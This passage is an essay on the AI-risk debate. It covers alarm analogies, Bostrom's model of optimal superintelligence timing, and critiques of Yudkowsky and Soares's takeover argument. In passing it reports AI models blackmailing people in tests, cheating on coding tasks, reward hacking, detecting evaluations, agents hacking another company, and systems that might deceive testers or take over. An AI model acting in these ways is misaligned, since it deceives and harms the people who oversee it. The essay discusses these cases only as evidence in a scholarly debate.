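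The millennium bug is therefore a poor example for either side of the AI debate unless it explains which part of the story it means. Programmers knew to the second when the bug would arrive and knew how to fix it, but no one knows when superintelligence will arrive or how to fix the problems it might cause.

#### Arguing from one example

Scott Alexander wrote about such examples in 2024 on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone had argued that people once feared coffee, that coffee turned out to be safe, and that AI would therefore be safe too. Alexander compared this to arguing that because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish, AI must also be a fish. He added that the rulers who feared coffee houses would foster revolution had a point, since people did organise revolutions in them. *the doomers were right*, by algon33, also revisits old warnings about technology that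 people usually dismiss.

Alexander then noticed that he had liked Russell's story about Rutherford and the atomic bomb, which has the same form: an expert once wrongly called something impossible, so experts may be wrong about superintelligence. One such case refutes only people who are completely certain. To show more, Russell would have to show that experts who call something impossible are usually wrong, and the coffee argument would need evidence that groundless panics outnumber ignored dangers such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Listeners learn even less from an example if they know the speaker went looking for it. Alexander's objection applies equally to the example of February 2020.

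#### Warnings that come early

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander asks when a harmless outcome should count against the person who gave the warning. In his example, a doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug because it may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never made a false prediction, because "this may be unsafe" was true each time.

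The higher the probability a warner gave, the more trust they should lose when the event doesn't happen. Alexander imagines two theories about sending new weapons to Ukraine. In the first, each new type has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and in the second, there is no such risk. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three types of weapon arrive without a strike should still give the first theory a 48.5% chance of being true. If the risk in the first theory were 90% for each type, they should give it only about a 0.1% chance.

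The drug story is a good defence of people who said that each new AI model might be dangerous, as long as they gave low odds. But it assumes that some dose will kill. Everyone accepts that about drugs, while a sceptic can still doubt that AI will ever become that dangerous.

### The claim that AI is different

People who worry about AI often answer the record of false alarms by saying that AI is different. In 2026 one critic objected that people can use this reply to dismiss any base rate, meaning any estimate of how often similar warnings came true. They can grant that past technologies spread slowly but say a superintelligence would be clever enough to get around the obstacles, and they can discount the good behavior of today's models by saying these are not yet the kind of system in question. On the critic's account, no observation can count against their view, because they can imagine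 the future machine to be as powerful as their argument requires.

The objection identifies a real temptation, but base rates also have limits. The history of electricity is weak evidence about whether machines will be able to do all mental work, because electricity had no obvious way of doing it. A better test is whether someone who thinks AI is different from past technologies can name the difference, explain why it matters to the conclusion and predict what they will see if they are right. Hinton's claim that AI agents will seek control as a means to other goals can pass this test, since researchers can look for such behaviour in current systems, but the claim that AI "will be too clever for that" cannot. Anyone who rejects all comparisons with past technologies should also give up the comparison with Covid.

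### Whether false alarms make people ignore later ones

The fear that false alarms will make people ignore a real one comes from the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The boy was lying, but people now use "crying wolf" for honest warnings that turn out to be wrong. The best evidence about the effects of false alarms comes from weather forecasting, where the same people hear many warnings and can see what follows.

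In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different rates of false alarms. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between areas. The study could not show what residents were thinking, but in 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, though they did not seem to know that their county had more of them.

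Hurricane studies are more reassuring. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996, including people whom officials had told to evacuate for a storm that then missed them. The false alarm had little effect on whether they left the next time. A hurricane that turns away at the last moment is still visible on the news, so residents may have thought of it as a near miss.

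Nobody has comparable evidence for AI, because warnings about extinction are rarer and usually don't give a date by which they can be judged false. But American polls since 2023 show little sign that years of warnings have made people less concerned.

Even if false alarms weaken later warnings, some are worth having. *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, the villagers should accept up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. This assumes that they respond as well to the hundredth alarm as to the first. If each false alarm makes a successful response 1% less likely than before, the limit falls to about 55.

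Warners can also reduce the damage from false alarms by giving probabilities. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants used advice from a forecasting system to decide whether to salt roads on cold nights. More false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, but a small reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing helped more and led to better decisions. Unlike "I know," a forecast of a 10% chance of freezing is consistent with nine mild nights out of ten.

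## Russian roulette, surgery and the cost of delay

Someone who accepts that a technology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe still has to ask what people would lose by doing without it. Comparisons with Russian roulette imply that they would lose nothing. In the game, a player loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at their own head, with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. A player who puts the gun down is safe and gives up nothing. In 2023 Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published an article called "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette", and Stuart Russell made a similar comparison at a United Nations event in Geneva in 2024.

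Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because people are not safe without superintelligence either. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease can expect to live several more months. A bypass operation might kill them on the table, but if it works it will add many years of better health.

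The Russian roulette and surgery comparisons differ mainly in their payoffs. Roulette seems insane because the player has no good reason to play. If the player had a fatal illness and the prize were a cure, many people would pull the trigger at odds of 1 in 6, and the choice would be like choosing risky surgery.

The surgery comparison should also give the patient more time. Bostrom's patient has months to live, but Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 years. Few people with 40 years left would rush into an operation that might kill them tomorrow. Surgeons also have a record of how often a bypass kills and how much life it adds, but nobody has such a record for superintelligence.

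### The 97% threshold

Bostrom uses assumptions in place of a record. He gets 40 years of remaining life by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, so people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

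Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97%. If the technology adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, x has to be below 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life now, the limit rises to 67%.

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where he wrote in the comments that he had picked the number 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily and did not mean to call a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that, on his assumptions, life expectancy would rise despite that risk. He was answering people who assume that any large risk of extinction must lower life expectancy.

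The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom's later models usually discount the future by 3% a year. This reduces 40 expected years to the equivalent of about 18, and 1,400 to about 33, so the limit falls to 44%. (If life after launch is twice as good, it goes back up to 72%.)

People may also value each extra year less as they get more of them. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He models this caution with a curve from health economics, which implies that a person would refuse the toss. But if the future is not discounted, the curve also implies that the same person would accept a 93% chance of immediate death to get 1,400 years instead of 40. Economists estimated the curve from people's views about lives of ordinary length, so it is weak evidence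 about what anyone would risk for a thousand years.

An average also doesn't show who benefits. One LessWrong reader asked what would happen if only billionaires got the treatment. Suppose 1 person in 100 gets 1,400 years and everyone else still has 40. A successful launch then brings the average to about 54 years, so launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk is below 25%, even though 99 people in 100 would be risking their lives for no gain.

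### When to stop waiting

A heart patient can put off an operation until a better surgeon is available. Similarly, people can delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer, but more of them will die of ordinary causes in the meantime, which is the main harm of delay. The comparison gives no reason to delay preparation, because in Bostrom's model waiting helps only if safety research continues.

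A simplified version of the model ignores the years before launch, which count for little beside 1,400, and looks for the launch date that gives a person alive today the best chance of surviving to see a successful launch. Let p be the risk of disaster if people launched now, r the rate at which research reduces that risk, and m the yearly death rate. It is worth waiting longer as long as

r × p > m × (1 − p).

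The left side is how much the risk falls in a year. The right side is the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance of success, because people who die while waiting lose only the chance that a launch would have saved them.

An average of 40 more years of life implies a death rate of 2.5% a year. Suppose the risk of launching starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting the first year cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points but loses 1.25 points to deaths before launch (2.5% of the 50% chance of success), so it is well worth it. When the risk has fallen to 30%, waiting another year cuts it by 3 points but loses 1.75 (2.5% of 70%). At 20%, after about 9 years, the gain and the loss are both 2 points, and it is time to launch.

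If the aim is for humanity to survive, regardless of who is alive, ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, because new generations replace the people who die. The remaining reason not to wait is that something else might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, an illustrative figure, waiting is still worthwhile until the risk from superintelligence falls to about 1%, after about 39 years.

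| Launch date | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today survives to benefit | Chance that humanity survives to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| In 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

The best launch date for people alive today leaves a 20% chance of extinction, while the best date for humanity comes after most people alive today have died. The two dates are also far apart if the risk starts at 10%, as in the asteroid and plane analogies. Launching at once is then best for people alive today, because the risk is already below 20%, but waiting about 23 years is best for humanity.

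#### Bostrom's own figures

Bostrom uses the same death rate but also counts the years before launch. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, his basic model gives a wait of 9.4 years, so the simplification makes very little difference. The tables in the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the results change as he adds each assumption to the previous ones.

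| Assumption added | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (years of life only) | 9.4 years | None |
| The future counts 3% less each year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
| Each extra year is worth less than the last | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

With moderate safety progress, the recommended wait before launch stays between about 7 and 11 years. With slow progress, it jumps from zero to 29 years and back again, so the model gives little guidance in that case. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

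Faster safety research is better under any of these assumptions. In the basic model, if the risk falls by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best wait shrinks from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch is about 3% instead of 19%. Someone who wants a cure for ageing as soon as possible therefore has a strong reason to fund this research.

The 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the simplified rule gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the right answer on his assumptions is between those two figures.

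### Who the patient is

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. In his version, "everyone dies" means that the people alive today will die one by one and leave descendants, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a disaster that kills everyone together and leaves no descendants.

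The choice between the surgery and Russian roulette analogies is partly a moral choice about whether only existing people count. If they are the patient, the patient is dying and may reasonably accept a dangerous operation. Humanity as a whole is in fairly good health, with perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying out this year, so a high-risk operation on it is much closer to roulette.

A person-affecting view counts only people who already exist, while an impersonal view also counts people who may live later. Bostrom says he is using a person-affecting view. His earlier work mostly used an impersonal view, and in 2003 he showed that on such a view even very long delays can be right if they reduce existential risk. He had planned to include an impersonal analysis in the new paper but left it for later, and he told LessWrong readers that he might never write it.

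In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this restriction a "deniability clause". If anyone objects that the advice is reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only calculating what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chose to publish first, since the other analysis may come too late to matter.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected even more strongly. He wrote that, as a guide to policy, the view made about as much sense as that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to reach a goal. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also complained that the paper should have put its main assumption up front. Bostrom asked how it could be more up front than in the title, which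 ends "Mundane Considerations for Existing People".

Bostrom stated the assumption openly, including in the abstract, which the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in its post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). But Habryka is right that a reader could miss how much depends on it. The paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted that people would quote the paper without that condition, and Bostrom agreed that they might.

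#### How much existing people care about the future

Habryka also argued that existing people care about what happens after they die, so a paper about their interests should count that concern. Häggström makes the same objection. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for others who are alive now. He thinks the effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

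Some evidence supports Bostrom. He pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. Another reader cited a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked a plain question about it, but many did when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

Even modest concern for future generations can change how long it is best to wait before launch. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell only from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. In every case in Bostrom's table, the launch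 came at least four years later.

The same reader proposed a different test, based on a footnote in the paper that allows the risk of disaster to stand for the expected share of people who die. The simple model therefore assigns the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that 97% of people die while the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second plan monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom answered that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers match, and that the lottery would also make people's lives very unequal. His answer explains why the second plan seems worse than the model implies, but it doesn't make the first plan any better.

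### The patient's consent

Surgeons need the patient's permission to operate. Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis ignores what the patient wants and leaves the decision to a planner who adds up years of healthy life. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it whoever decides. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery analogy is still misleading. A heart patient risks only one life and can refuse, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks the lives of eight billion people, including those who refused. The roulette analogy is misleading in the same way, since its players risk their own lives.

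Häggström grants that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population instead. He is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey for this, but most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop.

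A vote would also have to settle conflicts of interest. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If a government gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date is earlier. A ban on superintelligence would therefore be worst for people who are already dying, which the roulette comparison leaves out.

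#### Other treatments

Heart patients can often take drugs instead of having surgery. Several LessWrong readers argued that medical research, perhaps aided by less powerful AI, might slow ageing without superintelligence. Others suggested preserving people's brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would make it sensible to wait longer, though he thought few people would choose preservation.

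He had already modelled a medical breakthrough. In one of his scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready but carries a 50% risk, and the best pause before using it widely is 1.3 years. If ordinary medicine has already cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause is 6.3 years, or 14.9 years if people also discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. But one reader pointed out that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Without that estimate, the model cannot show that people need superintelligence to avoid dying of old age.

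### Whether the wait would ever end

Another reader worried that the model would imply waiting forever. Suppose the best delay under the model is three years today. A year from now the world will contain new people, who also have about 40 years left on average, so the best choice might be to wait three more years, and so on.

This doesn't happen in the basic model, where the rule is to launch once the risk falls to a fixed level, 20% in the worked example. As long as research keeps reducing the risk, someone who repeats the calculation a year later will find the remaining wait a year shorter.

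Under the model, waiting forever can still be the best choice if research stops making progress. In the version with a 3% discount, it is best never to launch if the risk stays at 50%. If the risk falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years, by which time nearly everyone alive today would be dead.

Bostrom is more concerned that people would keep postponing the launch even when, according to his model, they should go ahead. Swimmers who have decided to get into cold water often put it off for one more minute, then another. The people in charge might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and so might their successors. He thinks competition would probably prevent such delays, unless a single company or an international body controlled the decision.

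### A short pause at the end

Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before using it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects researchers to learn much more about safety once they can study the finished system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after AGI is ready, then by 25% over the following year, and after that by only 5% or 10% a year. A pause of 1.3 years would then cut the risk roughly in half. At 5% a year, the same reduction would take about 13 years.

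This assumption makes earlier delay seem not worthwhile. Suppose AGI is 10 years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research reduces it by 5% a year until then. A 1.3-year pause at the end would bring the risk down to about 16%. But if people could build AGI immediately, the best choice under the model would be to skip the 10 years, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26%. The advice to hurry therefore depends on the guess that most of the safety progress will come at the end. The guess is plausible, since researchers can already learn things from misbehaving AI agents that they could not have learned in 2014. But a finished system might deceive its testers, who would then learn much less from it than Bostrom assumes.

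He also lists ways in which a pause could do harm:

- People might pause too early, decide that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered.
- Work might move to secret projects, to the military or to less careful countries.
- Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once it ended.
- A temporary pause might turn into a permanent ban.

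These are possibilities, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

A late pause also needs someone able to call it. Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new laws and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimated the current lead at a few months, shorter than the 1.3-year pause his model often recommends. A pause longer than the lead would require competitors to stop too, and they would have to agree to this before any of them was ready to launch.

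## Parables used as arguments in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a pause of a year or two would be far too short. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence, and they expect the ban to last for decades. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

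*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses parables to make much of its case. In one, gods play a game in which each sponsors a family of species. The god of the apes expects to win because of its creatures' brains, and the god of the redwoods objects that no animal can think its way into orbit. The middle third of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares use stories in place of evidence and never set out their premises clearly. They founded the company Mechanize to automate jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the debate. But their objection matters because the book's proposals are drastic. Collier notes in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, that one would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international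 monitoring.

### The comparison with evolution

The book's central analogy compares training an AI with the evolution of humans. To train a language model, developers start with billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine how the model responds. They feed it text, measure how badly it predicts the next word, and use gradient descent to change every number slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words the model works well, but nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation.

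Natural selection also works by small steps. It favoured genes that left more descendants, and it produced people who wanted food, sex, friends and status. Among our distant ancestors, these wants usually led to children. Today they also lead people to eat ice cream and use contraception, which would have been hard to predict from the rule that selection favours reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a lesson for AI:

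1. Training rewards outward behaviour, and many different inner drives can produce the same behaviour.
2. While a system has few options, its makers can't easily tell which of these drives it has.
3. As it becomes more capable, it finds new ways to satisfy its drives, and these may have little to do with what its makers rewarded.
4. An AI that a company trains to be helpful may therefore turn out to want something else.

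Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat all day. In the next, it prefers artificial chat partners to real ones and kills everybody. In a third, it discovers strings of nonsense that please it more than any conversation, much as opioids please people more than ordinary pleasures do. They keep adding complications because they think real training would produce many and nobody could guess them in advance.

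Besides their claims about what an AI would want, Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction of human extinction on the arguments that people would be in the way of almost any goal, and that a superintelligence would beat humanity as easily as a modern army would beat cavalry from 1825. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, agrees that a superintelligence with no wish to keep people alive could probably kill them, but calls for a better defence of the book's other assumptions.

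Yudkowsky and Soares say little about when the technology will arrive. They believe nobody could finish preparing for it with anything like present knowledge, so they want to delay it.

### Genes, parameters and childhood

Barnett and colleagues accept that natural selection and gradient descent both make repeated small changes towards some objective, but they see no further resemblance. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, or 750 megabytes, according to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the book's website. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome.

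Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training one program that then trains another. The second program may well develop behaviors that nobody could predict from the first one's objective, but this is weak evidence of what happens when developers train a system directly.

They think human learning is a closer match for gradient descent, because both change the network that produces the behaviour. A child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will fairly reliably come to agree. In that case, they write, "You do get what you train for."

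Mechanize Work's essay uses an example that favours its argument. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point defence of the book, S.K. answers that teaching people to condemn extramarital sex has not stopped them from having it. That may be because people are born with a sex drive and AIs are not. But an AI learns from an enormous amount of human writing before its developers teach it how to behave, so it also has tendencies before that training begins.

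Quintin Pope, another critic, had earlier raised a different objection to the ice cream story, which treats people as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into a world of supermarkets. Pope regards modern people as a new training run, because they never lived on the ancient savannah and learn from birth in the modern world.

Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could stop it, test the results and make changes. Breeding is therefore a better biological comparison, and *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a response to the book on LessWrong, proposes using it in place of natural selection. Breeders choose the animals that come closest to their aim. They get much of what they select for, although a trait bred for one setting can cause unwanted behavior in another, as when a border collie in a city tries to herd children.

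| Process | What it changes | Who sets the aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Nobody | People who want many things besides children |
| Selective breeding | Genes | A breeder | Dogs that herd sheep, and sometimes children |
| Growing up | Connections in the brain | Parents and others, in part | People who share many of their parents' values |
| Training an AI | Every parameter | Developers | Mostly helpful systems that sometimes cheat |

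The closer comparisons weaken the claim that an AI's wants will have almost nothing to do with its training. They still suggest that those wants will differ somewhat from what the developers intended. Such a difference does little harm in a border collie because the owner remains in charge, but it could do great harm in a system too powerful to correct.

#### Replies about training

Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered the difference between genes and parameters, and they think it makes the situation worse. They argue on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website that a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so the simpler way for evolution to produce people who seemed like good friends was to produce people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so an AI can learn to sound friendly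 without becoming friendly. They point out that a system can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

If they are right, this difference is a reason for more urgency. But it also undermines their main example. If the two processes are so different that we can infer little about AI from human friendship, we should also infer little from the human taste for ice cream. They would then need a direct argument about how AI training works. The same page includes a warning to use biological analogies with care.

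A reader of the Mechanize essay replied that developers have less control over the parameters than it implies. The reader argued that developers choose a measure of error and a rule for updating the parameters, both simple enough to fit easily into DNA, and the training procedure then sets each value. But developers also choose the training data, which gives them far more influence than the comparison with DNA allows.

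Another reply doesn't rely on evolution. Suppose developers train a robot to paint a barn red. It might come to want a red barn, approving looks from the owner, bright colours or smooth movements of its arm. Any of these desires would lead it to paint the barn during training, so rewarding the behaviour doesn't determine which desire it learns, however finely the procedure adjusts the parameters.

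This is the strongest form of the book's argument, and it shows that unintended wants are possible, but showing that they are likely would require evidence about which solutions training tends to find. A robot that only likes moving its arm might stop painting as soon as its owner gave it something else to wave at, and developers could notice that and retrain it.

### Whether anyone can test the theory

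Barnett and colleagues' other main objection is that nothing an existing AI does seems to count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say a friendly chatbot is poor evidence of friendly motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work plans to poison the office. The comparison is a little unfair, because people have long experience of colleagues, who very rarely poison anyone, but no experience of superintelligence.

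Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour by AIs as evidence, saying it is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Their examples include models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or encouraged users' delusions, and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human failings, and rare ones. S.K. replies that human drives would be little comfort, since the Germans who supported the Nazis had them too. Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", because Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about current AI when those facts support it and rely on pure theory otherwise.

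Defenders reply that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems. In the same way, people pursued what they wanted at the expense of reproduction on a large scale only once they could make reliable contraceptives. S.K. points out that no current AI could take over or survive without people, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. Models may also detect when researchers are testing them.

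This reply is reasonable, but the more firmly defenders insist that good behaviour was to be expected anyway, the less the behaviour of today's systems can count as evidence for or against the theory. Suppose you give the theory a 50% chance of being true, and are certain that today's systems would behave well if it were false. If they would also have a 90% chance of behaving well if it were true, seeing them do so should lower your confidence in the theory only to 47%. If that chance were 30%, your confidence should fall to 23%.

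Yudkowsky has also said that it is easier to predict where a process will end than what will happen on the way. A commenter in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* replied that people can forecast the climate in 2100 without forecasting tomorrow's weather, but that such forecasts almost always come with predictions for 2040 and 2070. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* also agrees with Barnett and colleagues that a theory about deep learning should make testable predictions about earlier systems.

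Yudkowsky did make one prediction of this kind. According to Collier, he expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has spent years there. Some people also credit him or MIRI with predicting how today's models would misbehave, but a commenter on the Mechanize essay pointed out that researchers had seen such behaviour before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for moving towards its goal but lost none for moving away, so it rode in circles.

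The critics argued that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so the list must now include hacking another company. The break-in does not show whether the agents had alien drives, but it is the kind of evidence that Barnett and colleagues said was missing.

#### One try or many

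Engineers made cars and planes safer by building them, watching them fail and fixing the faults. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will not work for superintelligence, because engineers can learn only from systems too weak to kill everyone, and their methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between these weak and strong systems. They write that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and correct problems.

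Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about gradual progress with another parable. If people enslaved unfriendly dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly the dragons grew, because they would roast their owners once mature. The parable assumes that the owners learn nothing useful while the dragons are young. Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence depends on a sudden jump in AI ability that they barely mention, although Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs one. Slow progress would give engineers more practice, but they would still eventually have to trust a system that could defeat humanity.

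The story of Sable assumes that people learn very little. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no serious safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus found that implausible. By the time mathematicians proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026, OpenAI had paused training twice over safety problems. The pauses support Kraus's view, though they may not have been enough.

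### Barnett's case against most AI analogies

Matthew Barnett had made a broader case against such comparisons in January 2024. He collected examples that compared AI to alien slaves, an octopus, an engineered virus and the Terminator, and complained that people often choose an analogy for the image it evokes. He also asked why the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. Hinton makes a similar comparison with his tiger cub.

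He agreed that the chimpanzee example shows an AI could seem friendly and later turn on people. But listeners may take it as evidence that this is likely, and the golden retriever would then be equally good evidence that it is unlikely. He made the same point about evolution, which shows that training for one thing can produce another, but not how often this happens.

Barnett also worried that analogies carry unintended associations. For him, the word "alien" suggests a creature with no shared history or culture, and perhaps a Hollywood monster bent on extermination. People disagree about whether future AI will have any of these features. A speaker who uses the word only to say that AI will be hard to predict may still leave the audience with a detailed and false picture.

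He thought analogies were fine for explaining an unfamiliar idea or conveying how the speaker sees a problem, provided that nobody treats them as arguments. They can also serve as cases in a reference class, as long as the speaker does not leave out any that suggest the opposite conclusion.

The evolution analogy has trouble meeting this last condition. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist and a sceptic, the pessimist offers the evolution of human intelligence as his empirical evidence. The sceptic wanted evidence about AI, not "the same analogy to an unrelated field". The pessimist could reply that evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, but then he has only one case. If he also counts breeding, childhood and existing AI systems, the results are much more mixed.

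### Hanson's vetted abstractions

Robin Hanson raised a related objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that natural selection and human brains had done nearly all the designing on Earth so far, and that neither could do much to redesign itself. An AI able to rewrite its own code could redesign itself, so he expected it to improve far faster than past trends suggested. He admitted that this was "still mere analogic reasoning" and could support only qualitative predictions at best.

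Hanson compared the arrival of machine intelligence with earlier jumps in growth, such as those that followed farming and industry. He said his concepts came from research on economic growth, which thousands of people had tested over decades, whereas Yudkowsky relied on a new theory of his own.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky replied that someone could predict Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock either by noticing that other people have died of it or by knowing that coniine, a poison in hemlock, stops nerves from controlling the muscles. He thought Hanson was using the first method, and that farming, industry and self-improving AI were too different to belong in one group.

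Knowing the cause is better, provided you really do know it. People know what coniine does because chemists and doctors have studied it, but nobody had studied a mind rewriting itself. Economists had tested Hanson's concepts, but only on economies in which people did all the research, so the concepts may fail where machines do it.

In a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that they use untested abstract ideas. He suggests trying such ideas on real examples and checking whether related ideas give the same answer. One reader objected that doctors before the twentieth century also had well-respected theories, and that only experiments showed how many were wrong.

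### Metaphors in law and policy

Analogies can affect laws even when nobody offers them as arguments. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Maas (2023) collected 55 comparisons for AI and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for or what side effects it has. The comparisons include a brain, an alien, a tool, a slave, a weapon and "the new electricity".

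Maas found that such comparisons can influence which technologies people develop, which effects researchers study, which problems reach politicians, what remedies they consider and how judges apply the law. For instance, official Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as tools to think with rather than as machines that might think. The Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

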